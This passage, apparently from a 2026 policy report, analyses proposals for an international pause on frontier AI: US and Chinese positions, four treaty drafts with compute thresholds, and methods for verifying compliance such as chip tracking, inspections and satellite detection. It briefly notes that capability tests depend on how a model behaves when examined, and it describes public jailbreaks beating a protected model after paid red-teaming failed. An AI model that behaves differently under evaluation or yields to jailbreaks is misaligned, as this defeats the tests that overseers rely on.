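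In October Sacks made a narrower objection to a different text, a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The arithmetic supports this, since ten thousand H100 chips, a modest cluster by 2026 standards, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Any pause with a fixed compute threshold would have the same problem.

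The administration's main alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord is about AI in general, not just superintelligence in the usual sense.

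*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check this monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the other three layers. None of these layers limits the size of a training run or the speed of development.

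The accord is voluntary but leaves open putting its measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

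On 3 December the White House added deadlines. The six companies agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the arrangement for independent assessments and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the question is fair.

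The administration has been stricter about some individual models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities (Fortune, 2026). American officials will evidently hold back a product when they see a specific danger to national security. But both cases concerned access to finished models, and a company can use an unreleased model to help train the next one.

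### Congress and Beijing

House Republican leaders sided with the administration. On two television programmes on 13 September, Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. He also wanted the heads of the companies to meet the president, and they signed the accord 16 days later.

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. The Sanders and Casar bill is the main one that calls for international agreements. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026)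 expects the president to veto any strict bill, and Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of both chambers. Londono, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the likely veto because it pushes Congress towards a lighter law. Congress also can't negotiate a treaty itself if the president is unwilling to.

Chinese officials have talked about losing control of AI for at least as long as American ones. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must remain under human control and that governments need ways to respond to its risks. Zeng Yi, a scientist who has advised the Chinese government, warned the same meeting about human extinction. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition among countries over AI would lead to a "grey rhino", a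 large and obvious danger that people ignore.

None of these warnings about an uncontrolled race is a call to stop training. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 likewise supports human control but objects to countries using technological monopolies or exclusive groups to obstruct others' AI development. A government can want more safety research and international rules while also wanting far more AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

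China might find an international halt especially unattractive because it would freeze the American lead. Guest's side payments could help offset this, and access to advanced chips is an obvious one to offer. Amodei's September plan would make that harder because it combines coordination with China and continued export controls on chips. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If the American government followed this advice, it would be asking China to accept limits while refusing what China probably wants most in return.

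### Who wants what

Support for restraint can mean support for slower development, binding domestic rules, or an international halt. Most people quoted in news stories about a "slowdown" hold only one or two of these positions.

| Person or group | Slower frontier development | Binding rules at home | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | Want the tools for it | No request in the statement | No request in the statement |
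| Amodei | Yes | Yes, with power to block training | No, but wants coordination with China |
| Altman and Brockman | Yes, through shared limits | None in their November essay | None in their November essay |
| Trump and Sacks | Trump opposes it; Sacks says companies may slow down themselves | Prefer voluntary commitments; Sacks might accept some rules for true frontier companies | No |
| Speaker Johnson | Opposes a moratorium | Leaves safety to the companies | No |
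| Sanders and Casar | Yes, through a pause | Yes, including a ban on superintelligence | Want international agreements against superintelligence |
| Chinese government | Warns against reckless competition | Already has some, such as its 2023 rules on generative AI | No public request |

By Guest's definition, a risk awareness moment has probably happened among the leaders of some American AI companies. They are asking for measures that would have sounded extreme from a chief executive in 2023. It has probably not happened among the officials in Washington who could open negotiations. The president had seen the same incidents and still chose voluntary audits. Chinese officials are harder to judge because they rarely argue about these issues in public.

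### Does company support help a pause?

Company support could help because organised interests influence US policy, as Gilens and Page found, and the companies restricted by a pause would normally be its best-funded opponents. A senator who wants strict rules can now quote the people who build the models. Some of Amodei's measures would also prepare governments better for a pause. Evaluators who had worked inside the companies would know training runs firsthand, and an agency that could block one run would already have much of the legal authority needed to block them all.

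The record since July is less encouraging for supporters of a pause. The employees asked for government help with an international effort, but two months later the government produced a voluntary domestic accord, which their employers signed. The companies' public concern may have made this easier, because Sacks could present their promises as a reason no law was necessary. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's stronger proposal then got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, OpenAI's essay of the same day took a similar view of the risks.

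So far, company support has made slower and more closely inspected development in the United States more likely, but has done little to bring about an international halt. It may have made a halt slightly less likely by giving worried politicians a milder policy that the industry approves of. That could change quickly if a company such as Anthropic concluded that it could no longer build its models safely and asked governments to stop everyone.

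Company leaders also influence what kind of restriction governments consider. In September Amodei suggested pacing the frontier either by limiting the compute that companies spend on research into new capabilities or by blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. Parekh observes that, unlike a compute cap, it also wouldn't directly reduce chip sales. But relying on capability tests is a serious disadvantage between governments that distrust each other, because the results depend on how a model behaves when examined, whereas an inspector can count chips without trusting the company that owns them.

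## What would the agreement restrict?

The published drafts would mainly restrict the amount of computation a developer may use in one training run. They differ on how low to set the limit, who may change it, how to respond when a country breaks it, and when to lift it. Under the strictest draft, a university laboratory would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors to run a few dozen AI chips for two weeks. Under the mildest, a training run would stop only if an auditor judged the model too dangerous.

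### Four drafts compared

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains one of the first full treaty texts. Countries would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, for example by requiring outside audits. They would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it took, and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits.

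The 2023 text bans possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, and the article that sets the ban makes no exception for existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Read literally, the text would now oblige governments to remove software from people's own computers.

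Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let AI safety institutes trigger a pause but would not halt anything when it took effect. The institutes would set a compute threshold and test models above it at intervals during training, with some access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one buys.

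This treaty doesn't make clear who bears the burden of proof. Developers are supposed to convince the institutes that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but governments must pause development only if the institutes find that the risk is unacceptable. Test results will often support neither conclusion. Negotiators would have to settle whether development may continue in those cases, because that determines whether the treaty is closer to a pause or to ordinary regulation.

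Al Ramiah and colleagues focus on how to stop a training run. They propose building limits into chips, licensing their use, tracking them from factory to buyer, and capping production. They compare this to income tax, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors pursue the rest later. They give 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a starting limit. An expert panel would revise the limit and could lower it whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less computation.

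The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed of the four.

| | Miotti (2023) | Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | Scher and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP for the ban, 10²¹ for regulation | AI safety institutes choose it | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | 10²⁴ FLOP for new models, 10²³ for further training of existing ones |
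| Banned | Making, owning or using systems above the limit; human-level AI of any size | Further development of a model with unacceptable risk | Training above the limit | Training above the limits; research that advances general AI |
| Allowed under watch | Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Models above the threshold that pass their audits | Licensed use of tracked chips | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; existing models in monitored data centres |
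| Who decides | Yearly conference, later an international agency | Network of AI safety institutes | Regulators, with an expert panel | United States and China, by consensus |
| Response to violators | National enforcement; reports to the UN Security Council | Each government stops the run | Fines and seizure of chips | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| How the halt ends | The agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | By implication, when the institutes accept the risk | Intended as temporary; experts revise the limit | No end date; both countries must agree |

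Governments have so far imposed milder duties at higher thresholds. The European Union's AI Act adds obligations for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. A ban at 10²⁴ would prohibit runs a hundredth of the size at which the order required only a report.

### One training run under each limit

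Take 1,000 H100 chips running for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, at a realistic 40% of their peak speed. That peak is 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Multiplying these figures gives the total for the run:

1,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost around $31 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

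| Limit | What applies above it | When this run crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation, in Miotti's treaty | After 42 minutes |
| 10²² FLOP | Approval by inspectors, in MIRI's draft | After 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model, in MIRI's draft | After 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on new models, in both | On the 30th day |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | The example limit in the "Pause Button" paper | Never; it would take almost ten months |

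The run breaks the 10²⁴ limit by less than 3%. If the chips had achieved 38% of their top speed instead of 40%, it would have stayed within the limit. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell whether the run had broken the limit.

A training run's total also depends on how the agreement defines an operation. An H100 can perform roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and MIRI's draft counts each of them in full, so the same chips could reach the limit in about 15 days. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers and has no rule for converting operations on smaller formats, so a developer and an inspector could defend very different totals for the same run.

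### MIRI's draft, article by article

Under Articles I to III of the draft, the parties promise not to develop superintelligence or obstruct reasonable steps to stop others from doing so. Nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, so the draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build it. The articles also create an executive council, at first only the United States and China, which decides by consensus, and a technical body that does the daily work. Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

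Under Article IV, a developer that wants to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP must submit its code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body may exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI has also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shares power more widely. The treaty's executive council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. A developer may start a medium-sized training run if the treaty's agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. Under the two-country version, a French university would need China's approval to train a fairly small model, and France might well refuse to join on those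 terms.

Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each country must register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres can stay where they are, and private owners keep their chips. Owners of small clusters may have to move the hardware and use it remotely. Countries must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing, it must be switched off.

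The cut-off of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that, assuming optimistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model but could not practically break the ban. A lower cut-off would be safer but harder to enforce, and Scher and colleagues already concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

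Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because better training methods would let developers build more capable models within the same limits. They cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered chips, and better AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields, and the technical body could track where they work now.

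Scher and colleagues call restrictions on AI research "normally a bad idea" but think they are unavoidable. Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The law's constitutionality remains unsettled because the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine in 1979, before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research would be harder to restrict than weapons design because thousands of people already know the methods, and many of them work in private companies.

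Articles X to XII deal with suspected violations. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

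Protective actions include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They are a last resort, so except in emergencies countries must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A country that attacks must publish the conditions under which it will stop and may not annex territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

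This system would work better against small countries than between the two largest AI powers. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data centre or a finding against itself. MIRI's other version requires only a majority vote for an inspection. Under the two-country version, a government that suspected its rival would have to rely on its own intelligence. It could then take protective action without the council's permission, subject to a later review. The draft therefore relies largely on the threat of attack to deter cheating by a great power, but each side might doubt that the other would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

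The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as the legal basis for strikes. That article recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers do not accept that this covers a strike on a country that is only training a model. Parties can promise not to object to such strikes on one another, but that promise would not bind a country that never signed.

Articles XIII to XV cover updates to the agreement and withdrawal from it. Officials test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits are still low enough. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, so the United States and China could change the obligations of every other party. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still face protective actions after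 it leaves. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its chip industry in order to leave the treaty.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Some supporters of a pause would base its limits on breakout time instead of FLOP. Breakout time is how long a party would need to reach a dangerous result after secretly or openly resuming forbidden development. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach, with limits meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb so that other countries would have time to react.

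For AI, negotiators would first define the danger, for example a system that can improve itself without human help, or one that would let a single person create a deadly virus. They would then estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to build such a system, starting from the models and chips that the agreement allows. If the estimate were too short, they would tighten the limits. If it were 24 months and other countries needed six months to notice a violation, those countries would have 18 months to negotiate, impose sanctions or intervene.

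Supporters have suggested a breakout time of two to three years, so that the true figure would still be at least one year if the estimate were badly wrong. A breakout time that long could require much more than a freeze. Someone who believes that companies are already within two years of fully automating AI research would conclude that developers should delete the weights of their newest models, such as GPT-6. Companies would resist that far more than a halt to new training. Deletion would also achieve little beyond a certain point, because anyone could start again from the best models already available for download.

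Limits on chips and limits on models can partly replace each other. With fewer chips, a violator makes slower progress, so the parties could safely keep more capable models. Scher and colleagues considered going further and requiring countries to destroy AI chips and the factories that make them, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would also lose access to today's AI.

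Breakout time is closer than a FLOP count to what governments care about, but it is much harder to measure. Analysts could calculate Iran's from its centrifuges and uranium stock. AI breakout time depends on research ideas nobody has had yet, and progress may speed up as models do more of the research. Two governments with different forecasts could disagree about whether anyone had broken the rules. The Iran deal avoided this problem by capping centrifuges and uranium, which inspectors can count, and choosing the caps to meet a goal of one year's breakout time. AI negotiators could choose FLOP and chip limits in the same way.

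### When the halt may end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at the terms for ending past treaties on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of the treaties sets conditions for lifting its restrictions once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how an unhappy country can leave. That may be good enough for a treaty on biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but a pause on AI is supposed to be temporary, so the parties would need some way to tell when it had succeeded.

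When the pause should end depends on why countries agreed to it. If the purpose is to keep humans in control of AI, the pause should last until researchers can show that they know how to do that. If the purpose is to stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons, strong safeguards against misuse might be enough, even if nobody had solved the problem of control. If the concern is mass unemployment, the condition might be a workable plan from each government to support people who lose their jobs. Two countries could sign the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for different reasons and discover years later that they disagree about whether the pause has achieved its purpose.

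Finke wants a condition for ending the halt that tracks the danger, leaves little room for argument about whether it has been met, and lets governments keep enough control to accept it. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to check, but it has no connection to the state of safety research, and companies could spend the final year preparing enormous training runs. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments may not let it decide for them. If the halt ended after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted it to continue would have a reason to cause one.

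Even a precise test can mislead. Finke describes an AI company that paid people to spend about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful requests. None of them got it to answer all ten, but when the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have lifted its restrictions too early.

Finke proposes postponing the question. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. The limits would expire unless the parties agreed on conditions or an extension, so a government that wanted to resume training could reject every proposal and wait. MIRI's draft instead keeps the limits in place until the United States and China both agree to raise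 them. A cautious government would prefer MIRI's rule, but one that doubts the danger might sign only if the agreement used Finke's.

The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, because that is how long the fastest large data centre took to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, the members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. MIRI demands 12 months' notice and the hardware, because it aims to prevent anyone, including former members, from building superintelligence. Finke assumes that damage to a country's reputation would be the main penalty for cheating. If so, strict exit terms could backfire, because a government that cannot leave legally may stay and train in secret.

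### How much to design before talks begin

None of these drafts is ready to sign, and supporters of an agreement disagree about whether that matters. Some say it hardly does, because governments usually begin with a shared goal and work out the rules as they bargain. Trade negotiators, for example, open talks without knowing which industries each side will protect. The nuclear powers wanted to avoid nuclear war long before they agreed on inspections, and they dealt with testing, the spread of weapons and missile numbers in separate treaties. On this view, governments need to start with agreement that the risk is real and some confidence that they can check compliance.

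A finished plan can even make agreement harder. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union also said it wanted to abolish atomic weapons, but it rejected the American arrangements, and the talks failed. China could likewise reject an American institute's draft, however careful it is.

Others worry about how the agreement would be carried out once it is signed. Al Ramiah and colleagues want engineers and regulators to start building the controls now, before governments need them. Scher and colleagues think leaders may suddenly become willing to act and should have measures ready to adopt quickly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of leaving inspections for later. It has none, and governments negotiated from 1995 to 2001 to add them before the United States rejected the result. Governments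 ran trial inspections at chemical plants in the late 1980s, several years before they finished the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Both sides have a point, because the "details" include both choices for negotiators and engineering work. Negotiators can choose between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and they probably should, since the choice is partly political. But engineers have to build and test a tamper-proof chip monitor. If a treaty depends on a device that isn't ready, governments will have to wait for it after they sign, or stop training without being able to check on one another. Early talks are a good reason to start the engineering sooner.

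Finke would impose the limits on AI first and leave the conditions for lifting them until later, because AI develops much faster than the damage to the ozone layer did. He compares the problem to the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to studying the ozone layer without promising to cut emissions. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol.

### Starting with transparency

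Governments could also begin with measures that restrict nothing. Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage sequence as one possible path, not a recommendation. First, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both governments would start tracking chips and funding research on verification.

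They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and give each other confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, including what the systems can do and where the data centres are. Each would warn the other before a very large training run. They would wait until these measures were in place to negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and to test ways of checking that the limits are kept. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and, eventually, building superintelligence.

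This route requires much less of governments at the start. A president could agree to exchange reports without asking any company to stop training, and officials on each side would learn whether the other side's declarations matched their own intelligence. The reports would be useful even if the talks went no further, because a country that knows the locations of its rival's data centres is less likely to mistake ordinary construction for a secret project.

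But developers could keep training larger models throughout the first three stages, and the sequence has no timetable. In the same paper, Scher and colleagues argue against waiting, because chips will spread and governments may start building secret facilities. The countries would then be negotiating over a larger and less visible stock of chips than at the start.

The parties could also declare their data centres in stages after an agreement takes effect, starting with those with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. This would match the work to the number of inspectors available, but it would also give a government that meant to cheat extra weeks to split up its smaller clusters and hide the chips.

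## Could compliance be checked, and how soon could the checks be ready?

Governments could probably check the largest data centres within about a year of deciding to, using inspectors, sales records and satellite images. They would need several more years to confirm what the chips are computing without exposing their owners' secrets, because engineers have not finished the equipment for doing so. Governments may never be able to find small hidden clusters reliably.

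An interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses the term "assurance dilemma" for this doubt about whether a rival will keep its word.

### Tracing chips from the factory

Checks would start at the chip factories, because there are so few. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

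Inspectors at these plants would record each new chip and follow it through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Their records would show how many new chips exist and where they first went. If inspectors could not follow a plant's output, the agreement could require the plant to stop production.

Chips are harder to trace after that. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think it would be impossible in practice to follow the paperwork for every chip through this network, and warn that companies can forge documents. No international register of chips exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts 20 possible mechanisms by readiness and rates a register as near-term,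 meaning it needs engineering work but no new science.

China also has its own chip factories, so American and Taiwanese records would not be enough. The Chinese government would have to let inspectors into plants it has built largely to escape American control. If China catches up in chip manufacturing, this approach gets harder, though the forecasts Ansari cites differ on how soon that might happen.

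Tracking new chips also doesn't cover those already sold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of the untraced chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. Even a known owner may keep chips in many places. Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large facilities.

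### Declarations, sales records and electricity

Each government would then declare how many chips its country has and where they are. These declarations would probably cover most of the world's stock, since large cloud companies have little to gain from hiding ordinary data centres. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventories and report twice a year. But a government could leave out chips it didn't want to admit to having. Ansari points out that American, European and British rules have all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

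Inspectors could compare the declarations with chip makers' sales records. If a country had bought 500,000 chips but declared 450,000, inspectors would ask about the other 50,000. There might be an innocent explanation, because chips break. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, the world would discard around 90,000 of its 20.2 million chips annually, so inspectors would need a register that tracks each chip until it is destroyed.

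Electricity records provide a separate check. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, which the local utility would notice. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power continuously, and Ansari found no published study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. The meters already exist, but foreign inspectors would need the host country's utilities to share the data.

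### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors could start visiting data centres "almost immediately with current technology", according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research. They would count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. Avellar and Grunewald describe the routine for export controls, in which the owner sends an inventory and floor plan in advance. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample, test that the machines work, and photograph what they find.

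They rate such visits as highly effective but expensive. Visits can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors about equipment that had already left.

Checking by video is cheaper than visiting in person. Nuclear inspectors already use sealed cameras, and an auditor could also direct staff around a data centre over a live link. Avellar and Grunewald consider video less reliable than a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing fake footage. They also suggest a programme, which nobody runs yet, that would choose chips at random and give the owner a day or two to deliver them to a nearby embassy, to show that the chips were still in the country.

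Some chips could report their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that only it holds. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

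Engineers have built a basic location check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia. The method cannot locate a chip in a warehouse or in transit, and a capable opponent could interfere with it.

All these checks work best on sites that inspectors know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once concentrated on the facilities that governments declared, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. It now uses a much wider range of information about each country. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres could likewise miss secret ones.

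### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off when other methods leave too much doubt, as does the MIRI draft, but people would then lose access to existing AI.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of evidence that could be used to check compliance while permitted work continues. Three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Two more use devices attached from outside: network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure things such as power use. The sixth uses security features inside the chips. Any one layer could in principle be enough to verify compliance. However, Baker, Kulp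 and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

The outside devices are especially useful because engineers could add some versions to chips already in use. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one such design. A tap records a cluster's traffic and commits the owner to that record, so any later change can be detected. The owner declares what the cluster was doing. Inspectors pick records at random, and a sealed facility cut off from the internet checks them against the declaration, for example by repeating part of the computation.

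Checking a random sample of the records keeps the work manageable. If 1% of the records came from prohibited training, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This depends on the records being complete, so Baker and colleagues also want sensors to confirm that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores monitoring a simpler point, the link between a data centre and the outside world, but all of these methods are still being researched.

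Software can also guess what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that it has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when the owner cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it on owners who try to mislead it. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs were prohibited and the software misclassified 5% of both prohibited and permitted jobs, it would catch 95 prohibited jobs and wrongly flag 495 permitted ones.

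Chips could eventually count their own operations. The H100 already has counters, but they were designed for debugging and would not stop a hostile owner. One proposal would put thousands of tiny locks on each chip to disable the chip once it had used up a licensed amount of computation. Another would place a monitoring processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototype of such on-chip mechanisms.

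A monitor can be useful even if it can be broken. Ansari argues that a government with a good laboratory might defeat the protection on one chip but could not afford to do so on thousands. It is enough for an attack to leave traces that inspectors can find later. A flaw planted in every chip at the factory would be more serious, so both sides would want to examine the design.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes doing without most of this technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already keep such records, so the plan requires no inventions. Inspectors could also enforce subtler rules than a FLOP limit, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research unsupervised. However, each country would have to show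 its rival nearly everything its leading AI companies do.

### How small a site could inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compared eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, including the draft by Scher and colleagues and the "Pause Button" paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. Seven of the eight call for on-site inspectors, seven for a register of chip locations, and six for satellite searches for hidden sites. Two, including the "Pause Button" paper, have no measures for finding hidden chips.

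They then asked what happens as violations need less computing power. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should still work, at a higher cost. But finding hidden chips gets much harder below the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, because small data centres look like ordinary commercial buildings, while very large ones have cooling equipment that looks unusual from above.

The next table combines their estimates with the arithmetic used earlier for a training run.

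| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most it could do in a year | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | High; difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Good, unless someone is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost 10 months | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Very low from outside |

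Satellites therefore cannot enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A site with 1,000 chips could break it in a month, and inspectors might well miss one that small. But the same site would need eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Detection is much better at preventing a secret project as large as the biggest training runs than at catching every breach of a low limit. A low limit could still be worthwhile as algorithms improve.

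If inspectors track all new chips, a hidden stock can't grow, so the main search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Inspectors can also pay informants, who may notice things that satellite images don't show.

The figure of 10,000 chips is shaky, as Koopmanschap and Barten admit. It rests on one public analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site might conceal one with 10,000 chips or more. The paper also leaves out consumer graphics cards, legal obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

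### Checking limits on research

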